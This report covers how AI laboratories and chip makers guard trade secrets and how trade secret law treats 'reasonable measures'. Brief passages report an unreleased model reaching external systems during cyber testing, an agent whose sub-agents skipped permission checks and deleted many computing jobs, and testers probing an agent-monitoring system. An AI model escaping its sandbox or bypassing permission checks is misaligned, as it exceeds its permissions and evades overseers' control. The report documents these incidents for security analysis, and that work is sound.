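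For ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend tagging each sensitive file with its compartment, sensitivity and handling rules. If Ana tries to sync the Heron specification to a private cloud account, the operating system reads the tag and blocks the transfer. Other settings can restrict printing, screenshots and copying text into unapproved programs, and the company bans USB drives on these machines except under supervision. When legitimate work requires an exception, someone must authorise and monitor it.

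When files are tagged individually, a new file made from a tagged one may not carry the tag. ISL4 closes much of this gap by moving DLP into the kernel, the core of the operating system. When a program opens a tagged file, the kernel passes the tag on to any copy, export or intermediate file made from it. In the training-recipe scenario, any document the data researcher bases on the ALPINE summary inherits the summary's export restrictions. This resembles Bell and LaPadula's writing rule, except that an authorised person can approve an exemption, which the system records.

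Behaviour monitoring looks for unusual activity by people who have authorised access. The software learns what is normal for each user and automated account, then raises an alert when activity departs from it. Triggers could include a sudden rise in the number of files someone opens, a new route into a compartment, or an odd action by an administrator. Software that monitors the boundaries between compartments can also detect repeated copying from several compartments into one place. These patterns are easier to interpret than the opening of a single file. For example, if an employee's account starts collecting material from three other projects, security staff have a clear reason to ask why.

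Monitoring is useful only if someone acts on what it finds. At ISL4, a designated security team reviews significant departures from normal behaviour, using building-entry logs, travel records and communications as well as computer activity. Holders of powerful accounts must also take holidays and rotate duties. Whoever covers for them may notice irregularities that they could otherwise have hidden.

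Document marking helps a company trace a leak. At ISL4, every copy of a critical document carries a marker unique to one person or team. If a copy turns up at a competitor, the marker links it to a particular transfer, recipient and date. That narrows the search but doesn't prove who leaked it, since someone else could have stolen the recipient's copy.

A canary trap puts the marker in the content. The company gives different groups slightly different versions of a document, for example with one altered setting in a training recipe, and watches for a version to appear outside. The altered setting may survive even if someone retypes the document. The company has to choose changes that won't mislead the engineers who rely on the document. Canary traps and hidden markers can trace a leak only if the company sees the leaked material, and a competitor that uses a stolen recipe privately may never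 reveal it. Both methods may still discourage theft if employees know that copies are traceable.

Investigators also need records that the suspect could not have altered, especially when the suspect is an administrator. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend storing access logs on write-once media, which would make it much harder for an administrator who misused their privileges to erase the evidence.

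## What chip makers and AI laboratories do in practice

RAND's levels describe what a company could do to protect its secrets, but it is harder to establish what companies actually do. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own documents, and they choose what to publish. Much of the rest comes from unnamed sources in the press or from court cases that followed a theft. Those cases cover the controls in force when the theft happened, often years before the trial.

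AI laboratories publish more than chip makers do, partly because of a new law. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The law requires frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, as Anthropic explains when introducing its own. The security commitments in these frameworks are mostly about model weights, because a thief could use them to cause mass harm. Training techniques and chip designs get far less attention, though they may be worth as much to a competitor.

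### OpenAI's information tenting

In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing several unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported that the company had tightened its internal security. Under a practice known as information tenting, staff could learn about certain projects only after the company had "read them in", an intelligence term for formally admitting someone to a secret. Each tent is a compartment that keeps a project's code, data and even conversations from other teams, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

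The best-known example is o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI developed in 2024 under the codename Strawberry. McKay writes in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. Restricting conversation makes sense here because a rival could have gained a lot from hearing roughly how the training worked.

The report also described fingerprint scanners at the entrances to some work areas and stricter entry rules at data centres. OpenAI vetted staff more closely too, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*.

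Parts of OpenAI's infrastructure are air-gapped, or disconnected from outside networks, so a thief would have to carry the data out on a device. Other internal systems can reach the internet only with explicit approval. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* says the purpose is to protect model weights. The approval requirement should stop an engineer from uploading files to a private cloud account, but it may not stop someone who hides them in traffic to an approved service.

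The reason for the changes is less clear. McKay writes that they began in the summer of 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anyone with customer access can attempt this without an insider's help, so tenting would not prevent it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI said no single incident had prompted the changes and described them as part of its wider spending on security.

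Little is public about how many people are in each tent, who approves new members or how far software enforces the boundaries. Some staff found the early version too rigid, and OpenAI later began giving people access to the parts they needed. RAND's framework includes air-gapping only at ISL5, but one measure doesn't show which level OpenAI has reached.

### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how its practices fit the new rules in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The framework lists encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and approval by more than one person among the protections for unreleased model weights. OpenAI also screens and trains employees and contractors, and monitors internal activity for anything unusual.

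OpenAI also says that it runs models in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, and restricts outbound connections from them by default. This supports part of the Financial Times report, although it covers only how OpenAI runs models, not every internal system. OpenAI doesn't mention tenting in the document.

OpenAI doesn't identify any type of insider that could get past its controls, but some might. It also doesn't say how capable an insider the controls should withstand, so outsiders have no standard to judge them against.

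OpenAI reports several outside checks, including SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an independent accountant examines whether a company's controls worked as described over a period of months. ISO 27001 certification shows that a company has a system for managing security risks. The public cannot learn from either whether a skilled engineer with legitimate access could take the weights. OpenAI also lists red teaming, in which testers simulate attacks. This comes closer to testing for such a theft, but the framework includes no results.

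In August 2026, OpenAI said it was tightening sandboxes, network access and permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI was also rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the main statement of how it handles severe risks. Many research workloads remained on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Although an AI model prompted this overhaul, narrower permissions on research systems can also limit what a disloyal engineer can do.

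### The insiders Anthropic excludes

Anthropic is more explicit about whom it expects to stop. In May 2025 it introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). They include the two-person approval and the limits on outbound transfers from systems that hold weights.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, quoted in the online post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, includes internal employees among the attackers that ASL-3 should stop, along with criminal hackers and corporate espionage teams. But it excludes "sophisticated" insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Until Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state.

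Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The weapons risk that ASL-3 addresses involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, which gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request, was more likely to make this possible than theft. It added that the relatively few employees who could steal a model did not significantly affect the risk.

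This argument applies to catastrophic misuse but not to commercial theft. A competitor trying to avoid the cost of training would need only one employee who could take the weights. Under the exclusion, Anthropic promises the least protection against the people best placed to steal a model. Its commitment is more useful against ordinary employees, whom need-to-know access can keep away from the weights.

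Anthropic also relies on computers that other companies own, which makes it harder to say who counts as an insider. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the company's promise to resist corporate espionage must cover espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. According to the post, the replies suggest that Anthropic regards cloud providers' staff as insiders and their executives as sophisticated insiders, which would put the executives out of scope. The post calls it an extreme stretch to treat nearly all of a provider's employees as insiders. A technician who services the servers does have legitimate access to them, but the case is less obvious for an executive who would have to order someone else to open them.

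Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, though the specific measures may change. The policy no longer sets fixed lists of controls for future models. For AI that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, the company recommends that developers restrict even the insiders with the most access, including the chief executive, but says it can't commit to this unilaterally. At that stage, it plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems.

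Version 3.4 also narrows access to Anthropic's risk assessments. Previously, all employees with regular clearance were entitled to the complete Risk Reports. Anthropic now promises the complete version to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to everyone else with regular clearance. It cited the sensitivity of some of the information and the company's growth. One purpose of sharing the reports widely is to let employees object if the public version leaves out too much.

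Public evidence on how laboratories protect training techniques is weaker. Anthropic's (2026) policy history includes non-binding plans from October 2024 for multiple clearance levels, permissions for each role and compartments for each type of asset. The permissions would cover training techniques and hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose for a training run. Researchers would use tools that gave them no direct access to weights. Anyone who needed direct access would have to give a reason, use a hardware key and get an employee's approval, and the access would be temporary. Anthropic also planned to use fake weights as bait for intruders. It said many of these measures were already in place but did not specify which ones.

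Anthropic's more recent Risk Report, from August 2026, lists ten controls for protecting model weights, according to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Besides two-person approval and outbound limits, they include hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts and a block on all programs not on an approved list. Sophisticated insiders remain out of scope, and Anthropic says that no frontier developer can yet defend against them. It also withheld caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six, so readers can't tell whether two-person approval has exceptions.

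In one incident in the report, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff learned of the problem from the deletion, not the monitoring system, and might not have noticed if the agent had copied files instead. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the skipped checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee on sensitive clusters.

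Earlier that year, a staff member of METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, had spent three weeks looking for ways around Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has fixed some of them. The test did not cover the controls on weights.

### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

Google DeepMind bases its security levels on the five in RAND's 2024 report on model weights, SL1 to SL5. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could help people cause severe harm through weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. The plus refers to extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google's examples include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks for staff with sensitive access and round-the-clock incident response. Earlier versions recommended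 only SL2, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a staff member at the research organisation GovAI.

Measures to stop any one person from accessing the weights alone appear only at level 3, which Google recommends once a model has substantially accelerated AI development, and Google says only that this level "may include" them. Google can also accept weaker security than it recommends, for example if its protections match those on comparable models. But Google DeepMind says that its actual security may commonly exceed the recommended levels, so two-person approval could already be routine, though the framework does not commit Google to it.

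The new Security Level 2+ is about people stealing or altering the weights. The framework separately covers employees who use a model's dangerous capabilities themselves. Google says that background checks and access restrictions already deal effectively with this misuse, and that it needs no additional measures for now. Both judgements are Google's own. The GovAI commentary criticises the framework for not explaining when outside experts would take part or who can block a release.

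### The three laboratories compared

None of the three companies publishes a limit on how many people may have access to weights, although that number strongly affects the chance of a leak. OpenAI and Anthropic report requiring more than one person's approval for access, but neither says whether the second person watches what the first does after gaining it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
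|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders covered | Employees and contractors | Employees, with exclusions | Insiders in general, at Security Level 2+ |
| Insiders excluded | None named | Sophisticated insiders and those compromised by a state | None named |
| Maximum number with access to weights | None published | None published | None published |
| Approval by more than one person | Listed for unreleased weights | Two people must approve | Measures against lone access may apply at level 3 |
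| Limits on outbound transfers | Connections restricted by default where models run | Limits on transfer speed | Measures against data theft may apply at level 3 |
| Changes since early 2025 | New framework in May 2026, with tighter research permissions announced in August | Wider exclusion in May 2025, and narrower access to Risk Reports in July 2026 | Recommended level for misuse risks raised from 2 to 2+ in April 2026 |

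Outside estimates of how well these measures work are rare and informal. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of an industry group working towards SL5, guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, though some seemed much further behind. Thiergart added that weights were still sometimes stored on researchers' laptops, where limits on data leaving a central server would no longer protect them. The estimate dates from May 2025, so practice may have improved since.

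### How companies divide a chip design

An AI laboratory can keep its training methods in-house, but most chip designers need outside firms to manufacture their chips. The designer's architects decide how many cores a chip will have, how it accesses memory and how it exchanges data with other chips. Other engineers turn those decisions into code that describes the circuit, and test it in simulation.

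Software from suppliers such as Synopsys and Cadence converts this code into logic gates and arranges them into a physical layout. Designers can run the software on their own computers, so the supplier doesn't have to see the whole design, though its support staff may need part of it to reproduce a fault. These suppliers also license ready-made circuit blocks. They can encrypt a block's code so that the designer can use it without reading it.

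The foundry gives the designer a design kit, which contains models of how the transistors behave and rules for the size and spacing of features. The designer learns from the kit what the factory can make, but not how to make it. The designer then sends the foundry the finished layout, a file of the shapes on every layer of the chip. A skilled team could work out much of the circuit from the layout, but that would take far longer than reading the architects' specification.

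A packaging firm mounts the finished chip and connects it to other parts, which for AI processors usually include stacks of fast memory. The firm needs to know where the connections are and how much heat the chip produces, but it doesn't need the circuit code. TSMC offers advanced packaging as well as manufacturing, so for some chips one company does both.

| Company | What it needs | What it can usually do without |
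|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Specifications, circuit code and the foundry's design kit | The foundry's full process recipe |
| Design-software supplier | Sometimes a piece of the design, to fix a fault | The whole design |
| Foundry | The finished layout | Architecture documents and most of the circuit code |
| Packaging firm | The chip, its connections, and heat and test data | The circuit code and the process recipe |

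This division protects a designer from its suppliers better than from its own employees. The documents that are easiest to understand stay inside the design company, where engineers need them for their work. Linwei Ding's job at Google gave him access to documents that explained the TPU, so he did not have to reconstruct it from a layout.

### What is known about TSMC, Nvidia and other chip makers

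A foundry must keep rival customers' designs apart. TSMC manufactures processors for both Nvidia and AMD, and either might leave if it thought its layouts could reach the other. Brewer and Nash's rule covers a similar situation. An engineer who has just prepared one customer's design for production would ideally not move straight to a competitor's. TSMC must also protect its process recipes from its customers and equipment suppliers.

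There is little public evidence about how TSMC keeps its customers' work separate. TSMC has a strong commercial interest in doing so, but that doesn't show how many engineers can open a complete recipe, or whether managers check which customers an engineer has worked for. One clue comes from the Taiwanese case, where the weak point was the access of Chen's former coworkers, who still worked at TSMC.

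Nvidia and other chip designers can restrict access with the same basic tools as any need-to-know system. A designer can keep each chip's files in a separate project area on central servers and have engineers work through remote desktops, so that the files never reach a laptop. It can store a foundry's design kit in another area, open only to staff covered by the foundry's confidentiality agreement. Little is public about how strictly Nvidia separates its own chip teams in this way. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the policies of twelve companies, including Nvidia, but the security element they share is the protection of model weights, not chip designs.

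Google's controls on its chip secrets are the best documented because of the Ding case, in which lawyers on both sides could publicly challenge evidence about them. No laboratory's voluntary framework allows such a challenge. But this scrutiny came only after a theft, and it was about past controls.

### Who has checked these controls

Outside checks are most common for general security programmes, and much rarer for the access lists and compartments that matter most for insider theft.

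| Asset | Control | Who describes it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's project secrets | Tenting, fingerprint entry and offline systems | Unnamed people quoted by the Financial Times | None known |
| OpenAI's model weights | Approval by more than one person, encryption and logs | OpenAI | Audits of its security programme, with no published test against an insider |
| Anthropic's model weights | Two-person approval and limits on outbound transfers | Anthropic | None known for these controls; METR tested the monitoring of AI agents |
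| Anthropic's training techniques | Planned clearance levels and compartments | Anthropic | None known |
| Google DeepMind's model weights | Security Level 2+, including an insider-risk team | Google | Google reports penetration tests but doesn't name the testers |
| Google's TPU documents | Company-wide access to many documents, according to the defence | Court evidence | Examined at trial, after the theft |
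| TSMC's process recipes | Little public detail | Press reports of a court case | A court heard the theft case; no public audit known |
| Nvidia's chip designs | Little public detail | No detailed public account | None known |

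## What "reasonable measures" means in trade secret law

When an engineer leaves with a chip specification, the employer can win a federal trade secret suit only if the specification was a trade secret at the time. Even if the engineer acted dishonestly, the employer has to prove that the specification met every part of the legal definition.

### The federal definition

Section 1839(3) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code defines a trade secret. The definition covers financial, business, scientific, technical, economic and engineering information, including designs, processes, methods and code, in any form. Chip layouts, process recipes and training methods are clearly this kind of information, so disputes are usually about the definition's other conditions.

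| Condition | What it means | Chip information that would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable measures | The owner took reasonable measures to keep the information secret | A specification that the company emails to anyone who asks |
| Not generally known | Others who could profit from the information don't generally know it | A circuit technique that most chip designers use |
| Not readily ascertainable | Those others couldn't readily work it out by proper means | The outer dimensions of a chip already on sale |
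| Independent economic value | The information is worth something because it is secret | The codename of a cancelled project |

Until 2016, the definition of a trade secret referred to what "the public" knew or could find out. Congress then changed "the public" to people who could profit from the information, which made the test harder for a chip company to meet. A memory interface technique that every rival designer knows now fails the test, even though hardly anyone outside the industry knows how a memory interface works.

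Proper means include independent invention and reverse engineering, which is taking a product apart to learn how it works. A competitor may therefore buy a chip, open it and study the circuits. Improper means include theft, bribery and breaking a duty of secrecy.

A document can qualify as a trade secret even if every fact in it is public. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model instruction for criminal juries in California and other western states, includes novel combinations of public information and facts that an employee has memorised. It excludes the skills and talents an employee develops at work. An engineer who has tuned training runs for years may take that general ability to a rival, but not the settings of the last run. In practice, general skills and memorised facts can be hard to separate.

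The same definition applies in civil suits and criminal prosecutions. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made trade secret theft a federal crime, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) of 2016 allowed owners to sue over it in federal court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*. An owner who sues must prove each condition by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. Prosecutors must prove each condition beyond reasonable doubt, along with criminal intent. If jurors think a company probably took reasonable measures but still have real doubts, they should find for the company on that point in a civil suit, but they could not convict someone of stealing the secret on the same evidence.

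Prosecutors therefore depend on precautions that the owner took, often years earlier, and they have to show what those precautions were. According to the comment attached to the Ninth Circuit's instruction, they don't have to prove that the secret never leaked. That would be close to impossible for a document with many readers.

An owner who wins a civil suit can recover its losses and any of the thief's gains not already counted in those losses, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that amount in addition. The court can also forbid further use of the secret, but it can't stop an engineer from taking a new job merely because of what the engineer knows.

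### How a misplaced burden undid a $40 million verdict

The Ninth Circuit's *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026) shows how much can depend on which side has to prove a condition. Comet and XP make components for the machines that etch silicon wafers. In February 2018, three senior engineers left Comet for XP with thousands of confidential files, and nine days later they delivered complete designs and a development plan for XP's new products. One of them, Christopher Mason, had offered XP's recruiter a "turnkey" design while still working for Comet. The recruiter recorded the call and sent it to XP's chief executive.

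Comet sued under federal and California law. The two differ on who must prove whether the information was readily ascertainable, meaning that a rival could have worked it out lawfully and without much trouble. Federal law requires the owner to prove that it was not, while California law requires the defendant to prove that it was.

Comet dropped its California claims during the trial to simplify the case. The jury instructions required XP to prove that the alleged secrets were readily ascertainable. XP asked the judge to move that burden to Comet, while Comet asked him to delete the instruction. He refused both requests and gave the instruction unchanged. The jury awarded Comet $20 million in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages, and the judge later added a permanent injunction and more than $17 million in legal fees.

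In July 2026 the appeals court threw out the whole judgment and ordered a new trial on the three secrets that the jury had found XP misappropriated. The jury instruction was wrong about which side should win if the jurors found both sides' experts equally convincing on whether a rival could have worked out the designs. Under that instruction Comet would win the point, when it should have lost both the point and its claim to a trade secret.

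Comet argued that the mistake made no difference, because the jury had also found that the secrets had economic value. The Ninth Circuit rejected this, writing that information "can be secret without being useful or useful without being secret". The engineers' conduct didn't make the mistake harmless either, because the jury had to decide what a skilled outsider could have learned lawfully, regardless of what XP had done. XP's expert, Joshua Phinney, testified that anyone could measure a competitor's parts and that public patents disclosed some of the concepts. Comet replied that its data on materials and manufacturing variation could not be obtained in these ways, and that two of the three products weren't yet on sale when the engineers left.

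The damages were also a problem because Comet had asked for its full development costs for each secret, without separating what rivals could have worked out from what they could not. Judge Patrick Bumatay agreed that the instruction was wrong but dissented because he thought the evidence for Comet was strong enough that the jury would probably have reached the same verdict anyway. Comet Technologies' *Application to the Hon. Elena Kagan for an Extension of Time* (2026) asked the Supreme Court to extend the deadline for seeking review to 2 November. The proposed appeal concerns who must show that such a mistake was harmless, and would not change the federal burden of proof on ready ascertainability.

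The lawyer Maddie Fenton warns in *Not So Readily Ascertainable* (2026) that other states' rules may differ from federal law in similar ways. Under federal law, the owner must also prove that it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret. A company that can't show who had access to a document, or what it told those people about confidentiality, can lose on that point even when nobody disputes that an employee took the file.

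### Why owners must take precautions

The 1939 Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, listed precautions as only one of six factors for a judge to weigh. Courts had little sympathy for defendants who behaved badly and then complained about weak security. IPWatchdog's *Reasonable Efforts Require Care Consistency* (2022) describes a judge who compared such defendants to a car thief blaming the driver for leaving the keys inside. Precautions became a requirement as states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute, from the 1980s on. A 1995 Restatement leaves them out of its definition of a trade secret but still treats them as evidence of whether someone acquired a secret wrongfully, according to *Protecting Trade Secrets* from the Guide to Protecting and Litigating Trade Secrets.

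The best-known explanation of the requirement is Judge Richard Posner's opinion in *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991). Rockwell made newspaper presses and kept detailed drawings of their replacement parts. Two former employees, Fleck and Peloso, went to work for DEV, a competitor. Rockwell had fired Peloso after a security guard caught him taking drawings out of the plant. After Rockwell sued, it found 100 of its drawings in DEV's possession. DEV said it had got them lawfully from customers or suppliers but couldn't identify which ones.

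Rockwell kept the original drawings in a vault. Its 200 engineers signed confidentiality agreements and had to sign drawings out, but they could make copies to work from. Outside machine shops that made the parts got copies too, under agreements that required them to return the drawings. Rockwell didn't enforce this, and even let shops that had failed to win a contract keep theirs. Tens of thousands of copies were circulating outside the vault. The trial judge concluded that Rockwell had no trade secrets left to protect and dismissed the case without a trial.

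The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Chicago, reversed that decision. Posner explained that precautions help show how a defendant got the information. If Rockwell had guarded its drawings well, DEV was unlikely to have come across them lawfully, so a jury could infer theft without a witness. DEV's innocent explanation was more believable if copies were easy to get.

Precautions are also evidence that information is valuable. An owner who spends almost nothing on protecting information may not think it is worth much, and Posner asked why the courts should then spend money protecting it. This inference is weaker for a company that shares information widely to help its engineers work faster, because the company may have expected to gain more from sharing than it would lose to theft.

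Posner's remaining reason concerned fairness in damages. If Rockwell had given its drawings to customers with no duty of confidence, DEV could have got them from those customers without doing anything wrong, and Rockwell would have suffered the same harm with no claim. Damages awarded only because DEV stole the drawings instead would be a windfall.

The court held only that a reasonable jury could find that Rockwell had done enough, and sent the case back. Posner was applying Illinois law, 25 years before the DTSA, but his reasoning would apply equally well to the federal statute.

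### Notice to employees

The law professor Deepa Varadarajan gives a different reason for the requirement. Landowners don't have to fence their land to own it, so it is odd that the owner of a secret has to guard it. Varadarajan compares precautions to taking possession of property, which shows other people that it has an owner. On this view, precautions should mainly show employees and business partners which information the company claims and which it doesn't. An engineer who knows this can change jobs, or build on public knowledge, with less fear of a lawsuit.

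Giving employees notice of what is secret matters even when there is clear evidence of theft. A modern company may have a log of every file an engineer uploaded, so it doesn't need to rely on the strength of its defences to prove how the files left. It may also have development budgets that show the files' value. But an engineer who is about to leave can't tell from these records which of the thousands of things they learned at work are off limits.

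If the main purpose of reasonable measures is to give notice, restricting access may count for less than clearly identifying the secrets. The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, noted emerging case law on this point in the commentary to its draft model jury instructions for DTSA cases. Under that case law, general confidentiality policies, cybersecurity measures or need-to-know restrictions may be insufficient if the company hasn't tied them to the specific secrets at issue, according to IP Update's *Sedona Conference releases draft model DTSA jury instructions*. A rule that blocks most employees from a server doesn't necessarily tell the rest which files the company regards as trade secrets. The separate confidentiality agreement that RAND proposes for each compartment would do so more clearly.

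Labels can also become too common to be useful. Rockwell had put the same confidentiality notice on its part drawings and on assembly drawings that it gave to every buyer. DEV suggested that a company that claims too much should lose protection even for its real secrets. Posner rejected this because owners would then risk losing protection whether they stamped every document or missed one. His reasoning protects cautious companies, but engineers learn little from a "confidential" label on a chip layout if routine documents carry it too.

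### Is the requirement wasteful?

Critics say the separate requirement is redundant because, if the information is still secret, there is little reason to examine how the owner kept it that way. *Trade Secrets as IP Rights* (Lemley, 2015) cites the law professor Edmund Kitch, who saw no sense in requiring proof of precautions except perhaps as evidence that a secret exists. Other scholars object that the requirement makes companies waste money on restricting the spread of useful ideas.

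Lemley replies that trade secret law reduces spending on secrecy overall. In a 1970 case, someone photographed a DuPont chemical plant from the air while it was under construction, and the pictures could have revealed a secret process. DuPont could have built a temporary roof, but only at enormous expense. Because the court protected the secret anyway, other companies don't need such roofs. Lemley also cites Robert Sherwood's research on Mexico and Brazil, where companies with weak legal protection hired guards, avoided outside contractors and employed trusted relatives instead of better-qualified strangers.

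Lemley then explains why only secret information should qualify. Anyone who sees a paper clip can learn its design, so its inventor needs a patent. The maker of Coca-Cola can hide its formula, but might spend too much doing so without legal protection. Limiting trade secret law to information that companies can conceal therefore helps those that would otherwise overspend on secrecy.

This is a good defence of the rule that information must be secret, but a weaker one of the separate rule on precautions, because a formula can stay secret through luck rather than care. Notice is a better answer to the objection that the precautions rule is redundant, since secrecy alone doesn't tell an employee that the company claims the information.

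Whether the requirement is wasteful depends on how much protection courts demand. Posner warned that if owners had to take extravagant measures that hurt productivity, they would have less reason to invest in new methods. A modest standard adds little cost, because most companies would lock up valuable designs anyway. Still, Winston & Strawn's *Reasonable Measures for Protecting Trade Secrets* reports that courts dismissed claims for lack of reasonable measures in 11% of disputed cases filed from 2009 to 2018. The law firm counted only cases that reached court, so the figure leaves out companies that never sued because their precautions were poor.

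Lemley's comparison of lawsuits with physical security also needs some adjustment for AI companies. He argues that lawsuits are usually cheaper because a company pays for one only after a theft but must pay to guard every secret. He accepts, however, that a single fence can be cheaper if it protects many secrets. An access-control system has the same advantage, since the same software can cover thousands of documents. A lawsuit is also a poor substitute for security if the thief has taken the files to a country where an American judgment is hard to enforce.

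### Weighing cost against benefit

Posner judged reasonableness by whether an extra precaution would have brought more benefit than it cost, writing that "perfect security is not optimum security". Rockwell could have banned all copying, but teams of engineers would then have had to share a single drawing, and outside shops could hardly have made the parts.

As a rough formula, a precaution is worth adopting if

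(reduction in yearly risk of theft) × (loss if theft occurs) > (yearly cost of the precaution)

To use invented figures, suppose a chip designer faces a 2% chance each year that someone will steal a specification. Putting the specification in a compartment would cut that risk to 1% but cost $7 million a year, including the time engineers lose waiting for access. For simplicity, suppose also that a theft would destroy the secret's whole value.

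| Value of the secret | Expected yearly loss without the compartment | Expected yearly loss with it | Saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million | −$2 million |
| $700 million | $14 million | $7 million | $7 million | $0 |
| $5 billion | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | $43 million |

The same compartment is an excellent investment for the $5 billion secret but a poor one for the $500 million secret, so a company that protects all its documents equally is probably spending too much on some or too little on others.

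Each further precaution saves less. If each one costs another $7 million and halves the remaining risk, the second saves $25 million a year on the $5 billion secret and the third saves $12.5 million. The fourth would save only $6.25 million, less than it costs, so the company should stop after three and accept the remaining 0.25% yearly risk of theft.

The answer depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. If the original risk were 0.2% instead of 2%, the first compartment would save only $5 million a year on the $5 billion secret, less than its cost. The same would be true if the risk were 2% but a theft would destroy only a tenth of the secret's value. Grimes's estimates of how often people reveal secrets varied more than tenfold, so an error of this size is quite possible.

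Courts follow this reasoning loosely and don't calculate the result. Posner said that the question couldn't be answered as precisely as it could be asked. He thought judges should decide it without a trial only in extreme cases, because the answer depends on estimates from people who know the industry. Courts look at industry practice and the nature and value of the information, and measures that were reasonable in one case may be inadequate in another.

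Jurors get limited help with the comparison. The final version of the Sedona Conference's model jury instructions, published in May 2026, gives judges two options on reasonable measures, according to Cooley's *Sedona Conference Publishes Model Jury Instructions on DTSA’s 10th Anniversary* (2026). A judge can list example precautions for the jury to consider, or set out what each side says about the owner's precautions. The drafters worried that any example taken out of context could favour one side. For instance, a list that mentions encryption might make a company without it look careless even if its other controls worked better.

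Jurors can't be expected to know the security risks most businesses face or the options for reducing them, according to a guide for federal judges cited in *“Reasonable [Cybersecurity] Measures” for Digital Trade Secrets* (2025). They also hear the case after someone has taken the secret, when a missing precaution can look more obviously necessary than it did before. Expert witnesses can explain what similar companies were doing at the time, but the jury still has to decide how much protection was enough.

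### Similar tests in other laws

The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which most American states have adopted in some form, requires efforts that are "reasonable under the circumstances". The federal definition omits "under the circumstances", but courts consider the circumstances anyway. The European Union's 2016 directive uses nearly the same phrase as the Uniform Act, with "steps" in place of "efforts". The phrases are similar because the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property has a comparable rule modelled on the Uniform Act.

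Taiwan's Trade Secrets Act, which covers TSMC's process recipes, requires "reasonable measures", as US federal law does. China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law requires "corresponding" confidentiality measures. In guidance issued in 2020, China's Supreme People's Court told judges to consider, among other things, the secret's commercial value and how recognisable the measures are. The commercial value factor resembles Posner's balance, and the recognisability factor resembles Varadarajan's concern with notice.

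An owner that fails such a test may have no trade secret, as Ethisphere (2021) pointed out in discussing the draft European directive. Courts in Taipei, Shanghai and San Francisco could reach different results on the same facts, despite the similar wording. An American chip company suing a former engineer's new employer in China would have to satisfy the Chinese test, even if it had already won at home.

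## How courts judge open access, missing labels and missing contracts

Few companies guard a secret as carefully as their own policies require. An engineer forgets to mark a document, or a supplier receives drawings before signing anything. The federal statute doesn't list which lapses end trade secret protection, so companies have to look at how courts have treated them. In the cases below, contracts and clear instructions mostly mattered more than locks and access lists.

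### Boeing's unlocked papers

Dongfan "Greg" Chung worked on the space shuttle as an engineer for Boeing. In September 2006 federal agents found about 300,000 pages of company documents in his home. Prosecutors picked out six documents as trade secrets and charged him with economic espionage for China. A judge sitting without a jury convicted him and sentenced him to 188 months in prison.

In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Chung* (2011), Chung argued that four of the six documents contained no trade secrets. All four concerned a new antenna for the shuttle. Two listed the tasks and working hours needed to install it, and two were slide presentations. Boeing hadn't locked any of them away and had marked only the slides as proprietary. Its other precautions applied to everyone at the plant. Guards checked identification at the entrance, and Boeing reserved the right to search bags and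 cars. It also trained employees not to share documents with outsiders and had them sign confidentiality agreements, as Chung had done. The court held that these precautions were enough for all four documents, including the unmarked lists.

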